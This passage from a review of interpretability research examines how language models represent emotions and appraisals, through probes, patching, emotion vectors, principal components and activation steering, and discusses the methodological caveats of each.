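Later studies have complicated the claim about the middle layers. In *From Syntax to Emotion*, Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026) suggest that probes succeed there by detecting something that comes before emotion. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Each feature comes with a short description of the kind of text that activates it, so a researcher can see what the model has represented without choosing the concept in advance. They studied Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and Tak and colleagues had tested versions of all three.

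Shu and colleagues collected the most active features at the last token of each of 9,870 texts, grouped them by topic, and had GPT-4o-mini sort the topics into syntax, concepts (roles, events and situations that are not themselves emotions) and emotion. In an earlier version of the paper, they describe syntax features appearing first, then concepts, and finally emotions. They therefore argue that a probe in the middle layers probably detects concepts that tend to accompany an emotion, while features for the emotion itself mostly arise in later layers.

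The revised version no longer makes the three-phase claim in its main text, but it still places the emotion features that influence the answer in the middle to late layers. In Gemma 2 9B, ablation (switching features off) changed fewer than 20% of predictions in the early layers and about 80% in the final ones. These results can still fit with the model settling on its answer much earlier, because the hidden state has to carry that answer to the output, and removing emotion features near the end will change it. The knockouts on Llama 3.2 1B showed the same effect, with accuracy falling sharply whenever the researchers removed the hidden state.

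If concepts do come before emotions, that would fit appraisal theory, since a judgement that somebody else caused an event would count as a concept. But so would any topic that often comes up with a particular emotion, such as funerals or weddings, and Shu and colleagues did not separate appraisals from other concepts. They also sorted the features using descriptions, which are often written by language models and can be vague or wrong.

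### Good news and bad news

The depth may also depend on whether the event is good or bad. In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) studied three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, including Llama 3.2 1B, using 100 sets of good, bad and neutral messages. One set contained "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today", the same sentence with "rejected", and a neutral version about receiving an email. Venkatesh copied hidden states from the good or bad version into a run on the neutral one and recorded the layer at which this most changed the start of the model's reply. The effect peaked at 53 to 66% of the models' depth for good news and at 14 to 27% for bad news.

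In a 16-layer model, the range for good news corresponds to about layers 8 to 11, which agrees well with the earlier results for Llama 3.2 1B. The range for bad news corresponds to about layers 2 to 4, where patching the hidden state had no effect in Tak and colleagues' experiment. Much of this difference probably comes from the methods. Tak and colleagues patched only the last token, which had not yet received the information at layer 3. Venkatesh also patched the tokens within the message, and the effects tended to concentrate around the phrase that states the outcome, where copying the activations at a word like "rejected" in an early layer is nearly the same as changing the word.

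Venkatesh compares the pattern to the human tendency to process threats faster than rewards, but also offers a simpler explanation, that words such as "rejected", "failed" and "denied" are distinctive enough for a model to recognise without much context. The measure is another reason for caution, because it compares the scores of words like "congratulations" with those of words like "okay", "noted" and "sorry". It therefore captures how warmly the model is about to reply, not which emotion it would attribute to the user. The paper also does not make clear whether the search for the peak layer ignored the sign of the change. Bad news should lower the score, so a search for the largest increase would pick out layers where patching had the least effect.

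A different method gives the opposite order in some models. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) derived emotion vectors in six Gemma 2 models from stories about 171 emotions, and tested at which layer each vector starts to favour its own emotion word over most of the vocabulary. Positive words reached that point no later than negative ones in every model, and a few layers earlier in some. Hollowell notes that this readout cannot settle Venkatesh's causal question. Still, because the two methods disagree about the order, it is hard to accept "negative before positive" as a general fact about language models.

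### Differences between models and readouts

Hollowell's other result is stronger evidence against using a fixed layer number. In the versions with 2 and 9 billion parameters, the typical emotion word was already readable in the first layer. In the 27-billion-parameter versions, it became readable only at layer 23 of 46, in a single step. Size may not be the cause of this difference, because Google trained the two smaller models to imitate a larger one and trained the largest from scratch. The emotion vectors were also present in the early layers of the largest models, although they were not yet readable as words.

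Results for pleasantness vary in a similar way. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) correlated the main axis along which emotion vectors differ with human pleasantness ratings at each layer. In Apertus-8B, the correlation was close to zero for the first half of the network and exceeded 0.60 by layer 21 of 32. In Gemma-4-E4B, it was strongest early on, reaching 0.83 at layer 16 of 42, and with one set of stories it fell almost to zero by layer 18. Yet the overall arrangement of the emotion vectors in Gemma-4-E4B hardly changed over those layers. The model probably still encoded pleasantness, but pleasantness was no longer the main axis, which was the only one the method measured.

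*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) is closer to Tak and colleagues in both method and result. The accuracy of a linear probe for ten categories was roughly level from layer 8 to layer 17, with a peak at layer 11, then declined towards the final layers. The best probe classified 63.6% of new texts correctly, compared with 54.6% for a classifier that used only word frequencies.

Some of the disagreement disappears when detecting that a text is emotional is treated separately from identifying the emotion. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) makes this distinction and found that detection levelled off at 9 to 38% of the models' depth, while identification depended on middle to late layers. The paper compares this to the sequence in some appraisal theories, in which people register that an event is significant before they work out in what way. The comparison is loose because telling emotional texts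 from neutral ones is not the same as judging how much an event matters to somebody's goals. For example, a medical result reported calmly may matter a great deal to the writer.

*Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (Shou and Guan, 2026) studies jealousy in eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. It looks for two judgements that resemble appraisals and that psychologists consider central to jealousy. The first is that another person has done better, and the second is that the area in which they did better is important to how one sees oneself. For each judgement, Shou and Guan had Gemini 3 Pro write 200 pairs of short scenarios meant to differ only in that judgement, with the same topic, relationship and sentence structure. As a check, they included pairs that differed only in the day of the week. The representations of both judgements became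 stable in the middle to late layers, broadly where the appraisal scores level off in Llama 3.2 1B. Both judgements are narrower than agency or control, although the second is close to goal relevance.

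## Does the model represent the situation or only its emotional words?

A probe that classifies "I am absolutely furious about this" as angry may have detected anger, or only the word "furious". Keeman (2026) uses this example in *AIPsy-Affect* to argue that most studies of emotion in language models cannot distinguish the two, because their texts name the emotions being studied.

An appraisal probe can also predict ratings correctly without measuring the appraisal itself. If the model has already recognised anger, the probe can detect that and predict the ratings that usually go with anger. Removing emotion words from the texts addresses the probe's reliance on those words but not its reliance on the recognised emotion, which calls for texts where the appraisal changes and the emotion stays the same.

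Some texts in crowd-enVENT contain no emotion word, such as "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler" and "A housemate came at me with a knife". *AIPsy-Affect* therefore overstates the problem when it lists crowd-enVENT among the corpora that always mark the emotion in words.

Models' answers provide some evidence of the second problem. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), people and models rated scenarios on 17 appraisal dimensions. They also rated how important each dimension is for telling two emotions apart, across 90 pairs of emotions. Every model's importance ratings were related to the differences in its scenario ratings, but people's were not. We would expect this if models rate a scenario by recognising the emotion and recalling its usual profile, but it could also just mean that a model is a more consistent rater than a group of people.

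### Vignettes without emotion words

In an earlier study, *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman compared two sets of texts. The keyword-rich set has 80 crowd-enVENT texts with explicit emotion words, ten for each of eight emotions (rage, terror, grief, loathing, amazement, admiration, ecstasy and vigilance). The other set has 96 vignettes that Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote without emotion words or descriptions of anyone's inner state. One grief vignette describes a kitchen table set for two, with an untouched plate, cold coffee, a man's photograph and a small urn. Each emotion appears in three kinds of situation, so grief can follow a ruined career as well as a death. Every vignette has a neutral counterpart on the same topic.

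Keeman used the prompt from Tak and colleagues' study and, like them, recorded activations at its final colon. Keeman tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The base versions were trained only to predict text, and the instruction-tuned versions were trained further to follow requests.

The scores are AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random example of a category above a random example of something else. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The 12.5% that the paper gives as chance for the eight emotions applies to accuracy, not AUROC. The second column of the table shows where a probe for "emotional or neutral" levelled off on the vignettes. The next two columns give the best scores for sorting texts into eight emotions, and the last two show how the sorting probe performed when Keeman trained it on one set and tested it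 on the other.

| Model | Detection levels off | Sorting, keyword-rich | Sorting, vignettes | Keyword-rich to vignettes | Vignettes to keyword-rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B base | Layer 6 of 16 | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.961 |
| Llama 3.2 1B instruct | Layer 4 of 16 | 0.999 | 0.933 | 0.809 | 0.924 |
| Llama 3 8B base | Layer 4 of 32 | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.927 | 0.947 |
| Llama 3 8B instruct | Layer 3 of 32 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.925 | 0.950 |
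| Gemma 2 9B base | Layer 5 of 42 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.943 | 0.958 |
| Gemma 2 9B instruct | Layer 4 of 42 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.921 | 0.956 |

Emotional vignettes could be distinguished from neutral ones almost perfectly in all six models, with scores of 0.999 or 1.000. The keyword-rich set has no neutral texts, so it has no comparable score. Classifying the vignettes by emotion was harder, and scores fell furthest below those for the keyword-rich texts in the smallest models. Keeman concludes that models detect emotional significance early and without emotion words, and identify the specific emotion later, with some help from those words.

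The transfer scores are the best evidence that the two sets share a representation. Probes trained on the vignettes, which contain no emotion words, scored 0.92 or higher at sorting the keyword-rich texts in every model. The solved examples in the prompt do contain the words "joy" and "sadness", but removing them made no difference. Without them, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B scored 1.000 for detection and 0.938 for sorting.

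The detection probe may be responding to vividness instead of emotion, if the emotional vignettes are more vivid than their neutral partners. To test this, Keeman wrote 24 vivid texts about subjects such as watchmaking and tidal flats. At layer 10 of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, the probe classified none of them as emotional and gave them an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional. But these texts have no human stakes or relationships, while the neutral partners have people but little vividness. A probe that responded to vivid writing about people would therefore still pick out the emotional vignettes and reject the 24 texts. The scores for these texts were also still falling between layers 7 and 10, although detection had levelled off at layer 4, so the test does not fully rule out vividness as the explanation in the earliest layers.

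### Patching, knockouts and clustering

Keeman's patching results are hard to interpret. Copying activations from a keyword-rich text into a run on a vignette with a different emotion succeeded in all 17 attempts. Keeman takes this to mean that the patch carries a general signal that something emotional is happening, and that the model then works out the vignette's own emotion. That reading requires success to mean a correct answer for the vignette, but the paper defines success as a shift towards the emotion of the source text. If all 17 answers shifted that way, for example from grief towards rage, the patch carried the specific emotion, which would contradict Keeman's conclusion.

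The knockouts are more informative. Removing the attention output of layer 9 in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B cut accuracy by 52.5% on keyword-rich texts and by 91.7% on vignettes. Of the model's 16 attention layers, only one caused a drop of more than 20% on the keyword-rich texts when removed, compared with 12 on the vignettes. The narrow band of layers that Tak and colleagues found in this model may therefore depend partly on using texts with easily recognised emotions. In the two larger models, few or no layers were this critical for either set.

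The fourth method measured which texts have similar activations. In four of the six models, texts clustered more by set than by emotion. Keeman also tested whether vignettes about one emotion resembled each other across topics, but none of the 48 tests was significant after correction for multiple testing. With 12 vignettes per emotion, the tests had only about a 20 to 40% chance of detecting effects of the size observed.

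The study's main weakness is that one person wrote all the vignettes, and no independent readers checked which emotions they convey.

### Ordinary words can give the emotion away

Keeman checked the vignettes with fixed lists of emotional and positive or negative words. These lists contain few words like "urn", which is not an emotion word but is a good clue to grief. A probe can learn such clues from its training texts, so a fairer comparison would train a simple word counter on the same vignettes and test how well it sorts new ones.

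*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) describes matched stories that a language model wrote for 1,036 pairs of opposing concepts, such as admitting an error and hiding it. The stories for each pair shared a premise and characters. A scorer that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs could still tell unseen English stories apart, with a median AUROC of 0.986. A near-perfect score on matched texts is therefore weak evidence that a model represents the situation.

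Yet most of the concept vectors tested did not depend on a few distinctive words. For ten of the pairs, Scherbakov and colleagues replaced the 60 most distinctive words with fillers such as "thing" and "place" and recomputed the vectors in the model Qwen3-8B. They compared the old and new vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Eight of the ten scored between 0.94 and 0.98. This makes simple keyword detection unlikely for those eight concepts, although the many less distinctive words left in the stories could still have contributed.

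### How Anthropic extracted 171 emotion vectors

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories for 171 emotion words. It wrote 12 stories for each word on each of 100 topics, 205,200 in total. The researchers instructed it to convey the emotion through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances, without using the emotion word or its direct synonyms.

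They then ran the stories through the same model. For each story they averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion e is the difference between two averages:

vₑ = mₑ − m̄

Here mₑ is the average activation over all stories about e, and m̄ is the average over all 171 emotions. Subtracting m̄ removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction. Finally, the researchers ran the model on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the directions that accounted for half the variation in its activations, and removed those directions from every emotion vector. They took most of their measurements about two thirds of the way through the model.

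Keeman seems to be mistaken in counting these stories among the texts that name their emotions. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, generated a new set with the same prompt and Claude model, and found that none of the 300 stories checked by hand used its own emotion word.

The stories do rely on stock physical signs. Characters wipe their palms on their jeans in two of the five published examples for "nervous" and one of the five for "desperate". Hollowell measured how much such vocabulary could contribute by averaging the fixed numbers that Gemma 2 27B assigns to each token before the first layer. The similarities among emotion vectors built from these averages closely matched those at layer 31 of 46 (0.882, where 1 would be identical). The words of the stories, regardless of order, therefore account for much of how the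 emotions are arranged. The exception was arousal, the scale from calm to agitated, whose correlation with human ratings rose from 0.18 before the first layer to 0.67 at layer 31.

Hollowell also looked at the ordinary documents that activated each vector most strongly. Of the 148 that contained the vector's own emotion word, only nine had their peak activation on that word. So the vectors do not simply detect emotion names, but they can be crude in other ways. The passages that most strongly activated 16 fear-related vectors overlapped so heavily that Hollowell likens the vectors to a single detector of racing hearts.

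### Changing only the dose

Sofroniew and colleagues addressed the vocabulary problem most directly by holding the wording constant and changing a number. One of their templates was "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", with doses ranging from safe to dangerous. They measured the emotion vectors at the colon after "Assistant", just before the model's reply, and found that the activations varied with the dose.

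In a second version with a sharper contrast, the user reports feeling great because the Tylenol has taken away all their pain, and asks for help getting more. The dose is 1,000 mg in one message and 8,000 mg, which is life-threatening, in the other. At the digit that differs, Sofroniew and colleagues found no clear difference between the two messages in the early layers. In later layers the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, with the biggest gap at the colon before the reply.

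The user is equally cheerful in both messages, so neither emotional words nor the user's mood can explain the difference. The model has to combine the number and the drug with what it has learned about safe doses. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the activation on the user's words as an assessment of the situation, although they also found that the model has separate emotion vectors for the current speaker and the other speaker. The evidence is limited to a few templates in one model.

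In appraisal terms, the larger dose turns a benefit into a threat, while agency stays the same because the user took the pills in both cases. But the dose also changes how urgent the situation is and how much the user can still do about it. The researchers measured emotion vectors, so the test does not show whether the model represents a threat to the user's health before it represents fear, or connects the overdose directly with fear.

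### The control that appraisals still need

These experiments show that models represent something about the emotion category of a text even when it contains no emotion words, and that this representation can respond to the meaning of a single digit. It is still unclear how much the sorting of vignettes relies on words like "urn".

None of the experiments tested an appraisal probe, and Keeman's results make label leakage more of a concern. If a model can recognise grief from a description of a table and an urn, an appraisal probe can rely on the emotion label even in texts that never mention grief.

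The dog and the gate can show what a better test would look like:

- I opened the gate while my neighbour watched, and the dog ran into the road.
- My neighbour opened the gate while I watched, and the dog ran into the road.

Both sentences use the same words, so a word counter would score them the same. A probe for others' responsibility should rate the second higher, while the rating from a probe for goal relevance should hardly change. This pair controls for vocabulary but not for leakage, because the expected emotion also changes from guilt to anger. Controlling for leakage would require more pairs, in which the emotion stays constant. For example, a vet's warning might arrive on Monday and the dog die on Tuesday, or the dog might die on Monday and the warning arrive on Tuesday. The owner is sad either way, but could have predicted the death only in the first case. The late warning might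 also make the owner angry, so human readers would need to check each pair.

No published study appears to have run this test for agency, control or certainty, although several include parts of it. Keeman's *AIPsy-Affect* has 192 pairs of emotional and neutral vignettes. In one pair, a father discovers either that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund or that the fund has grown by 4%. The characters, setting and approximate length stay the same within a pair, but stakes, threat, loss and wrongdoing can all change together, and some of the wording changes too. Keeman notes that the set does not represent appraisal-based classifications of emotion. Shou and Guan's jealousy scenarios come closer to this test, but the two versions in a pair do not use exactly the same words. A study of how models represent causal attribution compares its probes with word-frequency and shuffled-label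 baselines. These can reveal when a probe relies on vocabulary, but they cannot separate an appraisal from the emotion that usually accompanies it.

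## How appraisal directions relate to emotion directions

The weights of a trained probe define a direction, so researchers can compare the directions from appraisal probes with those from emotion probes. If a model infers anger partly from the judgement that somebody else is to blame, its direction for anger might partly align with its direction for other-agency.

The usual measure is cosine similarity:

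cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

Here v · w means multiplying the matching numbers of two directions and adding the results, and |v| is the length of v. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the directions were (3, 4) for pleasantness, (4, 3) for joy and (4, −3) for other-agency. Each has a length of 5. Pleasantness and joy have a cosine of (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, so they point almost the same way. Pleasantness and other-agency have a cosine of (12 − 12) / 25 = 0, so they are at right angles. Opposite directions would have a cosine of −1. In Llama 3.2 1B, where a hidden state has 2,048 numbers, two random directions would usually have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero.

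### Plausible pairings, strongest in the early layers

Tak and colleagues compared the weights of their emotion classifier with the directions for pleasantness and other-agency at each layer of Llama 3.2 1B. The pairings were psychologically plausible throughout. For example, anger was associated with high other-agency and low pleasantness, as it is in the writers' ratings. The similarities were largest in the early layers, started to shrink around layer 10, and were close to zero at the last layer.

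They suggest that the model's early layers represent appraisals and emotions in a shared structure, and that the two gradually "decouple" as later layers specialise in other tasks. On this view, the model builds its emotion representations on appraisals, and the connection becomes unnecessary once the emotion has been determined.

The pairings alone are weak evidence for this. Both sets of probes were trained on the same texts, in which joy nearly always comes with a high pleasantness rating, and probes with such similar targets tend to have similar weights. A stricter test would train the pleasantness probe only on texts about one emotion, such as anger, and check whether its direction was still similar to the joy direction.

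### Do the concepts come apart?

The fall towards zero is also hard to interpret, because a cosine compares the weights of two probes and ignores how the activations vary. Suppose two of the numbers in a hidden state always rise and fall together. A pleasantness probe could put all its weight on the first and a joy probe all its weight on the second. Their cosine would be 0, but they would give identical predictions for every text. The correlation between two probes' predictions is

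corr = (v · Σw) / √((v · Σv)(w · Σw))

where Σ is a table of how much each number in the hidden state varies and how it varies with the others. This equals the cosine only if activations vary equally in all directions, and real hidden states do not.

The appraisal and emotion probes both still worked in the last layers, where their scores levelled off but did not fall. Joyful texts had high pleasantness ratings, so accurate probes for joy and pleasantness must have made related predictions from the final hidden state, regardless of the angle between their weights.

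Noise could also lower the cosines. Each probe has 2,048 weights, and only a few thousand texts remained after filtering to fit them. Random errors in so many weights tend to pull cosines towards zero, and the size of those errors may change with depth.

Another possible cause is that the late layers prepare one particular word. Joy and pride are about equally pleasant, so pleasantness does little to help a classifier tell them apart, and it may rely on signals specific to each word. But this alone would not bring the cosines to zero. If joy, pride, guilt, anger, sadness and fear had six directions at right angles, with equally many texts for each, a pleasantness probe that detected only the model's chosen emotion would still align with some of them. Given the writers' average ratings, the probe's direction would have a cosine of about 0.66 with the classifier's direction for joy and −0.35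 with the one for anger. So if the near-zero values are real, the pleasantness probe at the last layer probably detected more than the answer. If they come from noise or from the uneven variation of activations, they are weak evidence about leakage.

The high values in the early layers also need careful interpretation, because neither kind of probe worked well there. Both may have relied on the same crude cue, such as whether the text contained pleasant or unpleasant words. Tak and colleagues write in an appendix that the linear structure is not yet well formed in the first layers, which makes it hard to argue that a meaningful structure exists there and later dissolves.

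Other models do not show a general loss of pleasantness in late layers. Van der Ben and colleagues found that in Apertus-8B, with one set of stories, the main axis of the emotion vectors matched human pleasantness ratings best at layer 31 of 32. In Gemma-4-E4B the match did weaken, but the arrangement of the emotion vectors stayed much the same. The direction that best matched pleasantness kept changing, with a cosine of at most about 0.55 even between neighbouring layers, so a direction can evidently shift a good deal while the information it carried remains.

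### The case for valence and arousal

Many psychologists describe emotions mainly by arousal and valence, the scale from unpleasant to pleasant. James Russell's circumplex model arranges emotions in a circle on those two scales. If language models organise emotions in this way, an appraisal direction might be little more than a valence direction.

Researchers have used principal component analysis to look for the main scales. The first principal component is the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. The second is the direction at right angles to the first that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on.

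Sofroniew and colleagues applied this method to their 171 emotion vectors from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first component ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. It accounted for 26% of the variance and correlated at 0.81 with human valence ratings, which were available for 45 of the emotions. The second component accounted for 15% of the variance and separated serene and reflective states from angry or playful ones. It correlated at 0.66 with arousal ratings.

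The table compares these results with those from two later studies. The values for Claude and Gemma 2 come from about two thirds of the way through each model. Those for Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B are the highest at any layer and were obtained using stories written by Gemma.

| Model | First component, share of variance | Second component, share of variance | First component and valence | Second component and arousal |
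|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 15% | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 2B base | 32% | 13% | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 2B tuned | 32% | 13% | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 2 9B base | 30% | 14% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 2 9B tuned | 29% | 14% | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 2 27B base | 27% | 13% | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 27B tuned | 27% | 13% | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Apertus-8B | | | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | | | 0.83 | 0.41 |

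The valence result is robust to model size and instruction tuning, neither of which changed the correlation by more than a preset threshold in Hollowell's October 2026 study of Gemma 2. Much of the correlation may come from vocabulary. Sofroniew and colleagues call their own result unsurprising and suspect that a simple model of word meanings would produce something similar. Hollowell's study supports this for valence. It also built vectors from the stories' tokens alone, before the first layer, and in all six models their first component already had a correlation of about 0.5 with valence ratings. The second component was only weakly related to arousal.

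Arousal is much less stable. With stories written by Apertus, its correlation with the second component never exceeded about 0.21 in either of the models van der Ben and colleagues studied. In Gemma 2 2B base, the correlation was 0.50 at layer 17 and 0.66 at layer 18. When Hollowell computed the components from the 45 rated emotions alone, arousal corresponded to the third component in all six models, although the second and third were nearly tied.

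Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, found the same imbalance with 27 emotion vectors derived from Reddit comments. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first component had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's own valence ratings of the emotion words, while no single component exceeded 0.54 for arousal. Combining several components raised the correlations to 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, but the combinations were fitted to the ratings of only 27 words, which makes a close match easier. When the researchers tested the resulting axes on human ratings of 44,728 words, the correlations were 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal.

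A different method gives broadly similar results. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier for each pair of emotions and treated its accuracy as the distance between them. They drew a two-dimensional map from those distances and compared it with human valence and arousal ratings. The maps matched the ratings better than chance in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, 17 of 32 layers of Mistral 7B and 34 of 80 layers of Llama 3 70B. They were V-shaped rather than circular, with neutral at the point and positive and negative emotions along the arms. Some psychologists prefer this layout because strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant emotions tend to be high in arousal.

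### How much is left over

In these results, valence is the largest single dimension in the models studied, but the first two components, which roughly correspond to valence and arousal, explain less than half of the variance between emotion vectors. They account for 41% in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 40 to 45% in Gemma 2, with the smallest share in the largest models. The components also match valence and arousal only partly, since a correlation of 0.81 leaves about a third of the variation in valence ratings unexplained.

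Some of the remaining variance could come from noise or differences in how the stories were written. The participation ratio measures how widely variance is spread across components, and would equal k if k components shared all the variance equally. Hollowell obtained 6.9 for Gemma 2 2B base and 8.4 for Gemma 2 27B base. In the larger model, this ratio and the shares of the first two components imply that the third accounts for at least about 5% of the variance and at most 13%, the second component's share. A simple classifier distinguished the 171 emotions about equally well at every size, so larger models seem to spread the distinctions over more directions without losing them. Hollowell does not identify which distinctions the added directions carry.

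Choi and Weber report higher ratios, about 17 for Gemma 2 9B and 9 to 14 for Mistral 7B. Their measure of distance probably explains much of this. In Gemma the average accuracy was above 0.9 at every layer, so most pairs of emotions were almost equally far apart. Twenty emotions at exactly equal distances would give a ratio of 19. They conclude that the variation is diffuse. Only the first component, which resembled valence, repeatedly stood out from the rest.

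### What separates guilt, anger and fear

The main argument for dimensions beyond pleasantness and arousal is that guilt, anger and fear are all unpleasant, and agency best distinguished such emotions in Smith and Ellsworth's study. Arousal may help separate anger from sadness, but anger and fear are both high in arousal. *Too Categorical to be Human* associates both fear and hope with low certainty, so certainty groups an unpleasant emotion with a pleasant one, which a scale of pleasantness could not do.

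Models separate negative emotions from one another. When Sofroniew and colleagues sorted their emotion vectors into ten groups, sadness and grief fell into one group, anger and hostility fell into another, and fear was close to anxiety. Valence alone can't explain this separation, but the explanation need not be appraisal. A model could give anger and fear separate directions because they are different words that appear in different stories, without representing who caused the event or how certain it was.

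The appraisals also differ in how much information they could add beyond valence. Across the published average ratings for joy, pride, guilt, anger, sadness and fear, pleasantness correlates at about 0.7 with own control, 0.64 with own responsibility and almost exactly zero with others' responsibility. Six averages are limited evidence, but they suggest that a direction for others' responsibility would add the most. A direction for goal support would add almost nothing, since people's average ratings of goal support and pleasantness are nearly the same.

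### Do any later components match appraisals?

Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) make the most explicit claim about how appraisal and emotion directions relate, in *Emotions Where Art Thou*. They took neutral sentences rewritten to express different emotions, ran them through Llama 3.1 8B, and computed the main components of its hidden states. They interpret the first component as valence, the second as dominance or perceived control, the third as the tendency to approach or avoid something, and the fourth as possibly arousal. The order of the emotions along each of the first three components was similar from layer to layer, with average rank correlations of 0.87, 0.83 and 0.80.

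That stability shows the components are not random, but their names depend on how a few emotions are ordered along them. On the second component, fear and sadness were at the low-control end, and happiness and surprise were at the high-control end. Most of this order would also fit valence, and surprise is an odd example of being in control. On the third, anger was with fear at the avoidance end, although psychologists often associate anger with approach. Reichman and colleagues describe the resemblance to psychological dimensions as "surface-level" and acknowledge that many components mix several signals.

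*Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) separates control from valence more carefully. Across its scores for 27 emotions, valence and dominance, a scale related to control, correlate at 0.96, so dominance adds little on its own. The analysis then subtracts the dominance score that valence would predict. Annoyance (+0.10), anger (+0.06) and disgust (+0.04) score higher on dominance than predicted, while nervousness (−0.08) and fear (−0.04) score lower. The differences are small, but anger scores above fear, as appraisal theory predicts. These are scores for whole emotion categories, so they do not show whether a model represents how much control a particular person has.

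None of these studies matched a component to human ratings of agency or certainty. A partial check for control would be easy, because van der Ben and colleagues took their valence and arousal ratings from a lexicon that also rates words for dominance.

A model could encode an appraisal even if no component of the emotion vectors matches it. Emotion vectors are averages over stories, so they lose differences between texts about the same emotion, such as whether a grieving owner could have predicted the dog's death. An appraisal that varied freely within every emotion would not appear in the components. Finding it would require a separate probe and a test of whether that probe improves on valence and arousal. For example, researchers could try to separate texts about guilt, anger and fear using only the predictions of valence and arousal probes, then check whether adding an agency probe's predictions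 improves the results. To avoid label leakage, they would have to train the agency probe on texts that share an emotion.

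## Changing appraisal directions to change the inferred emotion

Tak and colleagues tested whether appraisals affect a model's answer, which the angle between two directions does not show. They changed the activations of Llama 3.2 1B as it processed texts from crowd-enVENT, and recorded which emotion it then named. In the gate story, the aim would be to make the model read the wind version but name the emotion it would name for the neighbour version, without changing the text.

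### Separating one appraisal from the others

The simplest intervention would be to add an appraisal probe's direction to the hidden state. But the directions overlap. Adding the one for other-agency could also change pleasantness, and a shift in the answer could then come from either. Tak and colleagues therefore first removed from each direction whatever it shared with the others:

z = (I − P)v

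Here v is the direction of the appraisal they wanted to change, and Pv is the part of v that some weighted sum of the other appraisal directions could reproduce. I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is, so the formula subtracts the shared part from v. The remainder, z, is at right angles to every other appraisal direction. They then scaled z to length 1 and added a multiple of it to the hidden state h:

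h ← h + β · z / ‖z‖

The number β sets how strongly the appraisal changes. A positive β raises the appraisal and a negative β lowers it. The later layers then run as normal, and the new answer is the highest-scoring of the 13 emotion labels.

To illustrate the effect of the subtraction, suppose each hidden state has two numbers, the direction for pleasantness is (1, 0), and the direction for other-agency is (0.6, 0.8). A text about a loss puts the model in the state (−1, −1). The emotion weights are (−1, 1) for anger and (−1, −1) for sadness, so anger scores 0, sadness scores 2, and the inferred emotion is sadness.

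The other-agency direction has a component of 0.6 along the pleasantness direction. Subtracting that component leaves (0, 0.8), and scaling the result to length 1 gives (0, 1). Adding this direction with β = 2 moves the state to (−1, 1). The table compares this with adding the raw direction at the same strength.

| State | Pleasantness | Other-agency | Anger | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: (−1, −1) | −1 | −1.4 | 0 | 2 |
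| Cleaned direction added: (−1, 1) | −1 | 0.2 | 2 | 0 |
| Raw direction added: (0.2, 0.6) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.8 |

Changing the activations along either the cleaned or the raw direction shifts the inferred emotion from sadness to anger. The cleaned direction leaves pleasantness at −1, but the raw direction raises it to 0.2, so the model would be inferring anger about an event that its activations now represent as mildly pleasant.

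The cleaned direction always leaves the other appraisal probes' predictions at that layer unchanged and changes the target probe's prediction by β‖z‖, which is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 in the example. The more an appraisal overlaps with the others, the shorter z is and the less a given β changes the target probe's prediction. This could be a problem for pleasantness because crowd-enVENT also has ratings for unpleasantness and goal support. If the set of other appraisals included both, the subtraction would remove most of the pleasantness direction, and scaling the remainder back up to length 1 would magnify any noise in it. Tak and colleagues used only a subset of the corpus's variables, which may have limited this problem.

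To change two appraisals at once, the researchers added or subtracted the two directions, then removed the overlap with any appraisals they wanted to hold fixed. They combined the directions at their original lengths, so the appraisal with the larger probe weights had more influence on the result.

### Results at layer 9

Layer 9 gave the clearest results. The table lists the shifts that Tak and colleagues describe. They report the same pattern for the combinations across the middle layers, roughly 9 to 11.

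| Change to the activations | Effect on the model's labels |
|---|---|
| Pleasantness raised | More joy and pride |
| Pleasantness lowered | More sadness, guilt and anger |
| Other-agency raised | More anger |
| Other-agency lowered | More guilt |
| Pleasantness raised, other-agency lowered | More pride, no joy |
| Pleasantness lowered, other-agency lowered | More guilt and fear, no anger |
| Pleasantness raised, predictability lowered | Surprise in place of pride |
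| Pleasantness lowered, predictability lowered | More fear than anger |

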